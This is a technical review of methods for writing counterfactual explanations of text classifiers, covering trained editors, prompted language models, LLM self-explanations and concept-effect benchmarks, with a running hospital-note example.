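Polyjuice, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2021, generates edits without any signal from the classifier. They built it by further training GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on pairs of original and altered sentences. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) describes how a user can request a type of change, such as negation or deletion, and mark where in the sentence it should go. To get a counterfactual explanation, the user generates a batch of variations, runs the classifier on each and keeps any that flip the prediction.

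Often, none of Polyjuice's rewrites flip the classifier's prediction. *TIGTEC* (2023), which introduces another method that masks and replaces important words, attributes this low flip rate to Polyjuice generating text independently of the classifier and without being required to change the class. In the same comparison, MiCE flipped the most predictions, but its texts differed greatly from the originals.

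Polyjuice generates edits independently of the classifier, so it can't search for quirks in the classifier's weights. An edit that flips the prediction is therefore less likely to be an adversarial example than one found by searching against the classifier. But a user who wants to know why the pneumonia patient's note was flagged may get a batch of negated sentences that don't change the prediction.

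### Smaller edits and other distances

*Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals* (Betti, Abrate and colleagues, 2023) keeps MiCE's general approach but changes the order in which the editor fills the gaps. MiCE fills them from left to right, while the paper's method, RELITC, starts with the gap where the editor's prediction is most certain. In "blood pressure was ___, and she was ___ and oriented", for example, the second gap is almost certainly "alert", and filling it first gives the editor more context for the blood pressure gap.

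On Yelp reviews, RELITC changed 12% of the words on average and flipped 94.3% of the predictions, while MiCE changed 24% and flipped 99.9%. On tweets labeled as sexist or not, RELITC again made smaller edits (29% of the words against 54%), but its flip rate fell to 78.4%, compared with 98.3% for MiCE. The average edit sizes cover only successful edits, so they exclude the texts that were hardest for RELITC to flip.

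On the tweets, RELITC flipped 97% of predictions when the target was "not sexist" but only 75% when the target was "sexist". Betti and colleagues suspect that the editor had too few sexist tweets to learn from, because they made up only 15% of the dataset. Mortality data have a similar imbalance, so an editor might be worse at making an admission note look high-risk than low-risk.

MiCE needs the classifier's gradients, which rules out classifiers such as random forests. Gilo and Markovitch (2024), in *A General Search-Based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, need only the predicted probabilities. Their program, TCE-SEARCH, builds up an edit from single-word changes. It can delete a word, insert or replace one with a word that a masked language model suggests, or swap in a word that is unusually common in the target class. It discards candidates that a language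 model finds much less likely than the original, and chooses which remaining text to edit next by the lowest value of

(1 − w) · g + w · h

where g is the distance from the original text and h is the fraction by which the target probability falls short of its threshold. With a threshold of 50% and a current probability of 20%, h is 0.6. The first search uses w = 1, which ignores distance and heads straight for a flip. Each later search halves w, so distance counts for more and the edits tend to get smaller.

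The user can choose any distance for g without retraining the editor. This makes the choice of distance explicit, but someone still has to find one that suits clinical notes. TCE-SEARCH did better than MiCE on four sets of reviews and tweets when distance was measured by sentence embeddings or by grammatical structure. The results on word-level distance were mixed, even though TCE-SEARCH could use about twice as much computation by Gilo and Markovitch's own estimate. It made smaller edits than MiCE on short film reviews (0.21 against 0.26) but much larger ones on Yelp reviews (0.56 against 0.27).

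TCE-SEARCH always returns a valid counterfactual, because it starts with the nearest training text that the classifier puts in the target class and returns that text if it finds nothing closer. For a clinical note, this fallback would be another patient's note. Though valid, it would be of little use to a clinician trying to understand why the classifier flagged this patient.

### Five methods on one classifier

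McAleese and Keane compared HotFlip, CLOSS and Polyjuice with two versions of FIZLE, which prompts a general-purpose language model (here GPT-4-Turbo, from 2023) to write the counterfactual. The classifiers were versions of BERT, a 2018 language model, trained to judge either whether a sentence about a film is positive or negative (SST-2) or whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI). McAleese and Keane used 1,000 examples for each task. Similarity in the table is 1 minus a normalized Levenshtein distance, so higher values mean smaller edits. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and researchers interpret lower values as more fluent text.

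| Method | SST-2 flip rate | SST-2 similarity | SST-2 perplexity | QNLI flip rate | QNLI similarity | QNLI perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| FIZLE-naive | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| FIZLE-guided | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

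CLOSS, which uses the classifier's gradients, flipped the most predictions on both tasks. Polyjuice and FIZLE produced text with lower perplexity, but on QNLI they failed more than half the time. McAleese and Keane conclude that for a task like QNLI, one can't always tell which tokens are important to the classifier's prediction without using its gradients.

That is probably true, but some of the flips in CLOSS's 99% may be adversarial examples that happen to consist of ordinary words. CLOSS changed very little of the text on QNLI, and McAleese and Keane didn't check whether the edited sentences had stopped (or started) answering the questions. A method that rewrites the answer so that a person would also change the label has a harder task, and it can fail because the classifier mislabels the result. When Betti and colleagues ran their classifiers on edits that people had written to change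 the label, only about three-quarters of the edits changed the prediction.

### Does it matter if the editor is a black box?

Delaunay and colleagues object to using one opaque model to explain another, as Kelly and colleagues do for images. They call a method transparent if it changes the words directly, and opaque if it changes a hidden representation of the text and then converts it back into words. They compared six methods on short texts: news headlines that might be fake, text messages that might be spam, and sentences from film reviews.

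Growing Net, one of Delaunay and colleagues' own methods, replaces words with synonyms, antonyms, and broader or narrower terms from WordNet, a lexical database. With a classifier based on DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), it flipped between 84% and 90% of the predictions, depending on the task. The opaque cfGAN flipped between 3% and 48%, but xSPELLS, also opaque, flipped 77% to 91%, so opacity alone doesn't prevent flips. The bigger problem with xSPELLS was that it changed the texts more than any other method did. The researchers left out MiCE because of the computing power it needs, so the study doesn't show whether a simple word list can match it.

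A flip is just as real when the editor that found it is opaque, but the opacity matters more for interpreting the changes the search didn't find. With Growing Net, an auditor can list every replacement that was available for each word. With a neural editor, the auditor can't easily tell whether an edit is missing because it wouldn't change the classifier's prediction or because the editor would never generate it.

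A simple list such as WordNet can supply an antonym for "good", but not a normal blood pressure to replace 84/50. Delaunay and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply in specialist fields, and that plausible edits need outside knowledge from a language model or another source.

### Perplexity and what people judge

Most of these studies use perplexity or a close relative to measure whether an edited text reads well. To compute it, a language model goes through the text and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it:

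perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

If the model gave every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. A low score therefore means that the model could predict the text well, even if the text makes no sense. cfGAN, which produced "shot kingdom intelligence", got the best perplexity-based plausibility scores in Delaunay and colleagues' comparison.

Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, checked perplexity against human ratings. They took statements from the committee that sets US interest rates, which a RoBERTa classifier labels as "hawkish" (favoring tighter policy), "dovish" (favoring looser policy) or neutral. They used Polyjuice, RELITC and PPLM to edit the statements and try to change their labels. PPLM steers a language model toward the target class as it writes. Native English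 speakers rated the fluency of the edits to 100 sentences from 1 to 5, giving 1,500 ratings. Central bank employees used the same scale to rate the fluency and plausibility of the edits to five of these sentences.

| Editor | Flip rate | Perplexity | Fluency (public) | Fluency (experts) | Plausibility (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 51% | 37 | 2.86 | 2.26 | 1.83 |
| Polyjuice | 34% | 91 | 3.40 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
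| RELITC | 74% | 101 | 3.43 | 3.90 | 2.12 |

PPLM had by far the best perplexity and the worst ratings from both groups. It often stopped in the middle of a sentence, which barely affects perplexity because perplexity is averaged over tokens. Across individual texts, perplexity had almost no correlation with the public's fluency ratings (−0.06). Edit distance had a slightly stronger correlation (−0.21), because people tended to prefer edits that changed less.

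The experts gave every editor low plausibility ratings. RELITC wrote the most fluent sentences but misused central banking vocabulary, and the experts complained of terms that were wrong or contradicted the rest of the sentence. Polyjuice used less jargon and scored higher on plausibility, although many of its changes were irrelevant. The study used only five sentences, so this ranking could easily change in a larger one. An editor might make similar errors in clinical text, such as calling a patient "hypertensive" while leaving her blood pressure at 84/50. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models in clinical evaluation, likewise argues that medical uses need stronger constraints on plausibility than general-purpose methods such as Polyjuice provide.

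Perplexity is unlikely to reveal that kind of error in a long note. Suppose an editor replaces one word in a 400-token note with an absurd one, and the language model assigns the new word a probability 1,000 times lower than the original's. If the other probabilities stay the same, perplexity rises by a factor of 1,000^(1/400), or about 1.7%. A model trained on few clinical notes might assign an equally low probability to an ordinary clinical abbreviation.

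The score also depends on which model does the scoring. In one of Betti and colleagues' tests, BERT filled the gaps without any special training and also scored the results. It gave the edited tweets a higher likelihood than the originals, which Betti and colleagues attribute to this double role. On short Yelp sentences, edits written by people had the worst fluency scores. They averaged 1.75, where 1 means as likely as the original, compared with 1.56 for RELITC and 1.38 for MiCE. People also changed far more of each sentence, so their scores may reflect the amount of change rather than bad writing.

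### What the editor adds

Like GANterfactual, a text editor can mix changes that affect the prediction with changes that don't. During training, editors such as MiCE and RELITC learn which words tend to accompany each class. Given a new target class, they write text typical of that class, which may include words that do not affect the classifier's prediction.

Suppose an editor rewrites the pneumonia patient's note for the target class "survives". It changes the blood pressure to 118/70 and "confused" to "alert", and deletes the mentions of kidney disease and the order not to resuscitate. All four changes are typical of patients who survive, and the predicted risk falls below 50%. But changing the blood pressure alone would have been enough. A clinician who saw only the full rewrite might conclude that all four changes were necessary.

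Searching for the smallest share of hidden words reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the editor fills every gap at once. Undoing the changes and rerunning the classifier is a more direct remedy. Four changes can be kept or undone in 16 combinations, which take seconds to test. Twenty changes have over a million combinations, and undoing them one at a time can miss redundant evidence, just as deleting findings one at a time did for the smoker with chest pain. Some combinations will also produce contradictory notes, such as one that calls the patient alert in one sentence and confused in the next.

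Editors can also miss features the classifier uses. An editor that has learned to write natural notes will probably never delete a section header or add a stray separator, so its edits won't show that the classifier responds to them. HotFlip's edits might, because its formula doesn't favor natural language.

Researchers don't always distinguish flips from faithfulness. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses "faithfulness" to mean whether an edit changes the prediction. It acknowledges that neither this measure nor edit size can show whether an edit changed the parts that mattered to the decision, and it adds a third measure, the share of changes that fall on words people had marked as evidence. This helps find irrelevant edits, but it measures agreement with people. MiCE's change from 7/10 to 4/10 could score badly if people had marked only the praise,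 even though the change showed something true about the classifier.

No answer key lists the correct edit for each text, so Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, proposed a test inspired by back-translation, which means translating a text into another language and back to see what changed. They feed the edited text back into the editor and ask for another counterfactual, and can repeat this many times.

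With two classes, the second edit has to restore the original prediction, and undoing the first edit always does this. If the first edit changed three words, the second therefore never needs to change more than three. An editor that changes seven words in the second edit has missed a smaller solution, and this is clear without knowing the best edit or asking anyone to rate the text. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because an editor that always changed ten words when one would have been enough could still pass by switching between the same two texts indefinitely.

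## Counterfactual texts written by large language models

A clinician can ask a large language model to rewrite the pneumonia patient's note so that the classifier wouldn't flag it. Models such as GPT-4 follow written instructions, so they don't need the extra training that the editors in MiCE and Polyjuice required.

The new note can explain different things, depending on which model made the original prediction. If a separate classifier flagged the patient, the language model only edits the note, and running the classifier on the new note shows whether the edit changes the prediction. If the language model itself estimated the patient's risk, its edit is a self-generated counterfactual. The edit is then a forecast that the same model would have predicted survival from the new note, and this forecast can be wrong.

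### Prompting an editor with important words

*Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) introduced FIZLE, the prompting method that McAleese and Keane later tested. The naive version gives the language model the text, the classifier's label and a target label, and asks for minimal changes that would switch the label. In the guided version, the language model first lists the words that caused the classifier's label, then rewrites the text by changing as few of those words as possible.

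Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried seven language models as editors for DistilBERT classifiers. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB), the topic of news articles (AG News), and whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). The table gives flip rates for three of the editors, with the normalized edit distance in brackets:

| Editor | Version | IMDB | AG News | SNLI |
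|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | naive | 99.6% (0.23) | 84.4% (0.28) | 78.0% (0.15) |
| GPT-4 (2023) | guided | 97.2% (0.14) | 82.4% (0.23) | 73.6% (0.15) |
| GPT-4o (2024) | naive | 99.6% (0.56) | 90.1% (0.55) | 79.4% (0.16) |
| GPT-4o (2024) | guided | 93.6% (0.39) | 62.5% (0.19) | 66.6% (0.09) |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | naive | 97.3% (0.52) | 75.4% (0.51) | 61.6% (0.47) |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | guided | 91.0% (0.45) | 47.5% (0.20) | 44.9% (0.22) |

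Listing the words first usually made the edits smaller, but it also made them less likely to flip the prediction. The newer GPT-4o wasn't clearly better than GPT-4. With the naive prompt, GPT-4o had the same flip rate as GPT-4 on film reviews but changed more than twice as much of the text.

The language model receives only a text and a label and has no access to the classifier, so its list of words is a guess at which ones mattered, presumably based on how people use them. If the hospital's classifier had flagged the woman because of a section header, GPT-4 would probably still list "pneumonia" and "confused". The prompt also states that the classifier's label was correct, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues explained only correct predictions. Their results therefore don't show how well FIZLE explains a classifier's mistakes, which are often what a developer most wants to understand.

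They also asked the language models for harder versions of each text that kept the correct label. On SNLI, DistilBERT's accuracy was 86% on the original sentences, 81% on GPT-4o's versions and 57% on GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 may have written harder sentences, but it may also have accidentally changed the correct label more often. Nobody checked the labels, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

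The guided version has another problem, which is that the language model may list words that aren't in the text. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *FitCF*, ran it with Llama 3 8B on news articles and found such invented words in 64.5% of cases. Their first remedy, ZeroCF, takes the words from a classifier instead. It applies an attribution method such as LIME or SHAP to a BERT classifier and puts the highest-scoring words in the prompt. Their full method, FitCF, also gives the language model worked examples:

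1. Group the texts in the dataset by similarity and pick some from near the center of each group.
2. Use ZeroCF to write a counterfactual for each.
3. Discard any that don't change BERT's prediction.
4. Add the remaining pairs to the prompt (ten for news articles, eight for film reviews), along with the important words for the new text.

With Llama 3 8B on news articles, FIZLE and FitCF both had flip rates of around 95%, but FitCF reduced the average edit distance from 0.61 to about 0.2. With the larger Qwen2.5-72B, FitCF raised the flip rate from 21.5% to between 39% and 77%, depending on the attribution method.

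However, these figures don't show whether the edits explain BERT's predictions, because Wang and colleagues counted a flip when the language model that wrote the edit gave the new text a different label. They used BERT to find the important words and screen the worked examples, but not to label the final edits.

They also tested FitCF with parts removed, using Qwen2.5-72B. On news articles, halving the number of worked examples cut the flip rate to between 14% and 18%. Leaving out the words marked as important to BERT changed the flip rate by five points or less for three of the four attribution methods. For the fourth, plain gradients, it fell from 77% to 42%, but the 77% had come with an average edit distance of 0.99, so Qwen had been rewriting almost everything. The worked examples evidently helped much more than the important words.

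### iFlip

FIZLE and FitCF make one attempt per text and don't tell the editor whether it succeeded. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, proposed a loop that does (two of the three had also worked on FitCF):

1. The language model edits the text toward a target class.
2. The classifier labels the result. If it assigns the target class, the loop stops.
3. Otherwise, the language model receives its failed edit with some feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

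The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, the words with the highest attribution scores, or the language model's written critique of its own edit. The table shows the results when Llama 3.3 70B (2024) edited texts for BERT classifiers. Similarity compares sentence embeddings, and 1 means identical. For SNLI, the table covers edits to the second sentence of each pair.

| Method | IMDB flip rate | IMDB similarity | AG News flip rate | AG News similarity | SNLI flip rate | SNLI similarity |
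|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE (naive) | 92.4% | 0.87 | 41.6% | 0.71 | 53.4% | 0.93 |
| iFlip, confidence | 99.6% | 0.88 | 89.0% | 0.47 | 64.2% | 0.84 |
| iFlip, SHAP words | 99.6% | 0.88 | 86.0% | 0.48 | 60.6% | 0.83 |
| iFlip, critique | 99.6% | 0.90 | 90.0% | 0.53 | 68.0% | 0.86 |

Here a flip is a change in the prediction of BERT, the classifier that needs explaining. On news articles, iFlip more than doubled the flip rate but changed the meaning of the text much more. Turning a sports story into a business story usually requires changing several names and events.

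An experiment with a smaller editor, OLMo 2 7B (2024), suggests that the kind of feedback hardly matters. Wang and colleagues ran the loop with no feedback at all, and also with randomly chosen words in place of the important ones. Averaged over four tests (one each for film reviews and news, and one for each sentence of the SNLI pairs), the flip rates were:

| Method | Average flip rate |
|---|---|
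| FIZLE, one attempt | 40% |
| Loop without feedback | 75% |
| Loop with random words | 80% |
| Loop with attributions (four methods) | 75% to 79% |
| Loop with critique | 78% |
| Loop with confidence | 81% |

Random words in the feedback worked slightly better than words chosen by any attribution method. Wang and colleagues observe that language models often rephrase whole sentences instead of keeping to the words in the feedback. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from making several attempts and stopping at the first success. Stopping matters because later rounds sometimes undid a flip when the loop continued.

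However, an editor that tries repeatedly may eventually cross the decision boundary because of some incidental change.

In a small study, three people rated counterfactuals for ten news articles on a six-point scale. One criterion was "completeness", meaning that the counterfactual sufficiently explained the model's decision. On this criterion, iFlip's counterfactuals averaged 5.1 and FIZLE's averaged 3.3, but people cannot tell whether a counterfactual explains the model's decision just by reading it.

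### Why the check needs a fresh context

A user can ask a large language model to write a counterfactual for its own prediction, which requires no gradients, second model or search. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. Each model made a prediction, edited the input to try to change that prediction, and then made a prediction for the edited input.

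In one case, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered 16 pounds to a school math problem about the weight of a box of sweets. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, the model changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model got 26 when it tried to solve it.

The model gave that last answer in a fresh context containing only the revised problem. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also ran the check with the earlier conversation included. On the math problems, the models reached the target answer 0% to 13% of the time in a fresh context and 17% to 86% of the time with the conversation. Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, went from 0% to 86%. The conversation contains the target answer, so a model can repeat it without solving the revised problem.

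The conversation can also lower validity. For hypothetical decisions such as whether to grant a loan, Llama 3.3 70B reached its target 90% of the time in a fresh context but only 77% with the conversation included.

A language model's prediction depends on everything in its context, so including the earlier conversation in effect creates a different classifier from the one that made the original prediction. The clinician wants to know what the model would have predicted if the woman had arrived with a different note, in which case there would have been no earlier conversation.

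### Measuring edits against a known decision boundary

A fresh context shows whether an edit is valid, but not whether a smaller one would have been enough. For a real note, nobody can check every possible edit. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, got around this with three tasks small enough to check completely:

- Income above $50,000, from age and education (1,920 possible people).
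- House price above $1.5 million, from floor area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 possible houses).
- Heart disease, from age, sex, systolic blood pressure and total cholesterol (1,936 possible patients).

They turned every combination into a short text and recorded each model's prediction for it. The resulting table contains each model's entire decision boundary for the task, so one can look up the prediction for any edit and find the nearest input with a different prediction.

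Each model then had to revise every input so that its answer would have been the opposite. One prompt asked for nothing more. The other asked for the smallest change that would fall just across the model's decision boundary, and explained how to measure distance:

d(z, z′) = (1/p) Σₖ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ

Here p is the number of features and rangeₖ is the difference between the highest and lowest values of feature k. A change of sex counts as 1. The distance runs from 0 for identical inputs to 1 for opposite extremes. The excess distance of a valid edit is its distance from the original minus the distance from the original to the nearest valid counterfactual, so an edit scores 0 when no valid counterfactual is closer.

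An invented heart disease example shows how the scoring works. Age ranges from 30 to 80, blood pressure from 110 to 180 and cholesterol from 150 to 300. A model predicts heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 140 and a cholesterol level of 240. The nearest patient in the table without that prediction differs only in having a blood pressure of 120, so the distance is (20/70)/4, or about 0.07.

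Without the request for a minimal change, the model might propose a 30-year-old man with a blood pressure of 110 and a cholesterol level of 150. The distance is (30/50 + 30/70 + 90/150)/4, or 0.41. The edit is valid, but its excess distance is 0.34. The clinician learns from it only that the classifier labels a young man with the best possible readings as healthy, as almost any sensible classifier would.

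When asked for a minimal change, the model might lower cholesterol from 240 to 225 and change nothing else. The distance is only 0.025, but according to the table the model still predicts heart disease. A clinician who believed this explanation would wrongly think that this reduction in cholesterol changes the model's prediction.

The seven models in the study, all from 2024 or 2025, mostly made these two kinds of mistakes. The heart disease results were:

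| Model | Validity, no limit | Excess distance, no limit | Validity, minimal | Excess distance, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 0.19 | 32% | 0.010 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 0.30 | 25% | 0.011 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 94% | 0.41 | 34% | 0.017 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 91% | 0.30 | 25% | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.47 | 23% | 0.071 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0.34 | 19% | 0.005 |
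| o3 | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.021 |

OpenAI's o3 had a validity of 100% on all three tasks when there was no limit on how much it could change. Its excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. In 34% of the heart disease cases, its counterfactual was the patient at one extreme of the possible values.

When the prompt asked for minimal changes, average validity fell from 97% to 36% on the income task. It was about 20% on the house price task and about 27% on the heart disease task. Even with this prompt, the models found a nearest valid counterfactual only 15% of the time on average.

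The small excess distances in the last column make the minimal edits look better than they were, because the average includes only valid edits, and a tiny edit is most likely to be valid when the patient was already close to the decision boundary.

### What the models got wrong

Mayne and colleagues considered three explanations for these failures. The first was that a model's decision boundary might move with the wording of the prompt. They reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its invalid edits stayed invalid under every wording.

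Trouble calculating distances may also have held back the models without step-by-step reasoning, which were right only 58% to 72% of the time when asked which of four houses was closest to a given one. But o3 was right every time and the two DeepSeek models almost every time, and all three still wrote poor counterfactuals.

The remaining possible explanation was that the models are poor at predicting their own answers. In 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning, the model never explicitly tried to predict its own answer, and it often treated the decision boundary as belonging to some other model. A new prompt instructed it to propose at least five candidates, predict its own answer to each and choose the best. Validity on house prices rose only from 21% to 23%, while excess distance increased from 0.025 to 0.033. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training doesn't reward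 a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

The tasks were artificial and had at most four features. Mayne and colleagues expect models to do worse with more features, and models seem likely to do worse on admission notes too. A practical remedy might be to let the model test its candidate counterfactuals in fresh contexts, as iFlip does with a separate classifier, instead of guessing the results.

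### Model size and prompts

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* reports more favorable results for large models. The 2026 paper covers ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model edited film reviews and pairs of sentences to change its own predictions. The share of predictions that flipped rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and its rank correlation with size was 0.87. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model flipped 4% of its predictions on average and the largest flipped 89%.

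Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and the quality of its counterfactuals. The two studies measured different things. A model can flip its own prediction for a film review by replacing "dull and predictable" with "gripping and original". To do this, it must be able to express praise as people do, which larger models do better, but it doesn't have to identify where its own prediction changes. The 2026 study measured how close the edits were to the original texts, but it couldn't compare them with the smallest edits that would have worked. Closeness also correlated only weakly with model size (0.32).

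The studies also tested models of different sizes. With the basic prompt, Qwen2.5 flipped 17% of its film-review predictions at 1.5 billion parameters, 81% at 14 billion, 92% at 32 billion and 94% at 72 billion. Most of the improvement came below 27 billion parameters, the size of the smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested. Larger models may well be better at writing texts that they label differently without being any better at locating their decision boundaries.

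In the tables published by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, the larger of two models from the same family had the higher validity in 12 of 18 comparisons that used a fresh context and the basic prompt. This contradicts the paper's statement that smaller models tended to produce more valid counterfactuals.

The 2026 study also tried a prompt like FIZLE's guided version, which asks the model to name the important words before editing. This prompt produced the edits that best matched the evidence people had marked in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task, and it kept the text closest to the original in 15 of 20. But it flipped 63% of predictions on average, about the same as the basic prompt (62%) and slightly fewer than a prompt that let the model see its original prediction while editing (65%).

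When some large models named the important words before editing a text, their edits matched human-marked evidence more closely but flipped the label less often. For Qwen2.5-32B on film reviews, the share of changes that fell on human-marked evidence rose from 43% to 60%, while the flip rate fell from 92% to 82%. Judging the edits only by whether they changed sensible words would therefore favor the less reliable prompt.

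Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also found that naming the important words first lowered validity for all seven models on the hypothetical decisions. Llama 3.3 70B's validity fell from 90% to 47%, while its average edit shrank from 30% of the text to 11%. On sentence pairs, however, Gemma 2 27B's validity rose from 23% to 72%.

### Newer models and explanations in words

The newest model in these three studies of self-generated counterfactuals is o3, from April 2025, so current models may do better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but had them explain their predictions in ordinary sentences instead of writing counterfactuals.

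The test was whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model predicts whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Five other language models then predict its answer for a second patient from the same dataset, who differs in at most two features. They do this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

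gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across seven datasets, including heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer, the 18 models' explanations had gains of 11% to 37%.

A sensible explanation might help the observers even if it came from another model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family. This is evidence that the models have some information about their own behavior that an outside model lacks, though the advantage is small.

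This is consistent with the 2025 results. Saying that age counted heavily in a prediction can help an observer guess the answer for an older patient, but a minimal counterfactual has to give the exact age at which the prediction changes. The results on model size were mixed here too. Gains rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the proprietary ones.

Explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In the breast cancer data, this error was 1.8 times as likely when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiotherapy, although the models' predictions depended most on how malignant the tumor was. Mayne and colleagues caution that their score is an average, which may not be enough where safety depends on the worst cases.

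## Measuring a concept's effect with paired texts and altered representations

In a search for counterfactuals, any small change that flips the prediction counts. A hospital auditing its classifier may instead want to know how much a specific concept, such as a patient's confusion, raises the estimated risk.

Confusion is a concept, a property that people can name and that a text may express in many ways. The pneumonia patient's note might call her confused, then record that she didn't know the date, and add that her daughter had to give the history. Deleting the word "confused" would leave two strong hints. To measure the concept's effect, one needs a second version of the note in which she is alert throughout and everything else is the same. The effect for this patient is then

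effect(x) = f(x′) − f(x)

where x′ is the text with the concept changed and f is the predicted probability. The average effect over n texts is

average effect = (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ)]

If describing the woman as alert lowers her estimated risk from 72% to 63%, the effect is −9 percentage points, which counts even though the prediction stays above a 50% cut-off. If the same change lowers another patient's risk from 20% to 17%, the average effect for the two patients is −6 points. An average can hide effects that cancel out. For example, changing the patient's sex might raise the risk for half the patients and lower it by the same amount for the rest.

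A method called CONEXP, for "conditional expectation", uses no second version and compares the average prediction for notes that mention confusion with the average for notes that don't. Because confused patients tend to be older and sicker, the difference would include the effects of age and of everything else that accompanies confusion.

### Restaurant reviews with human edits

Testing how well explanation methods estimate these effects requires pairs of texts that differ in a single concept. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) contains such pairs, made from 2,299 restaurant reviews. Paid workers rewrote each review so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned, producing 15,089 texts in total. Five people then labeled each text. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect had the intended value.

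The pairs can be used to compare a classifier with human raters even before anyone tests an explanation method. When the food changed from bad to good, a BERT classifier raised its predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and people raised theirs by 1.84. For service, the classifier's increase was 1.42 stars and people's was 0.98. For ambiance, the figures were 1.27 and 0.93. Abraham and colleagues describe the classifier's effects as well aligned with the human ones, but the classifier seems to overreact to service and ambiance.

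An explanation method has to estimate the effect for each review without using the human edit. Its error is the distance between its estimate and the actual change in the classifier's predictions. Abraham and colleagues used three distances, which compare the direction of the estimated and actual changes, their size, or both.

They tested six published methods against a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of better service on a review that praises the food but complains about a rude waiter, the baseline finds another customer's review that praises both the food and the service, then subtracts the prediction for the first review from the prediction for the second. The baseline did best overall, and only two of the six published methods matched it on any of the distances. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the baseline had predicted labels for all four aspects and was told which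 value the aspect would change to, while several of the other methods had neither piece of information.

Even the baseline was not very accurate. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) repeated the test with a similar classifier in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*. The baseline's error in direction was 0.83, compared with 1.00 for random guesses, and its error on the combined measure was 0.81, compared with 0.93 for random guesses.

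### Replacing the human editors

Human edits are expensive, and a new classifier's texts don't come with them. Gat, Calderon and colleagues tried two substitutes on the restaurant reviews in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023). In the first, a language model writes the edit. The second is matching, which, like the baseline, looks for an existing review that resembles the missing counterfactual. To find better matches, they trained a network to place each review close to its ChatGPT-written counterfactuals and far from reviews that differed in the wrong aspects.

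The table shows the average error for five classifiers, the largest of which was Llama 2 13B (2023). The second column uses one substitute text per review, and the third averages over ten.

| Source of the substitute text | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Trained matching network | 0.52 | 0.46 |
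| Review with the right aspects (the baseline) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the target value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The written edits were clearly better than the matches, although Gat and colleagues point out that matching can be up to 1,000 times faster. Averaging helped every method. Even averaging ten random reviews did about as well as using the single best match, so a lower error after averaging doesn't necessarily mean the matches are good.

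A third option is to train another model to imitate the classifier. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes one that learns from approximate counterfactual texts to mimic the classifier's predictions for both original and changed inputs. Gat and colleagues object that each new classifier needs its own imitation model.

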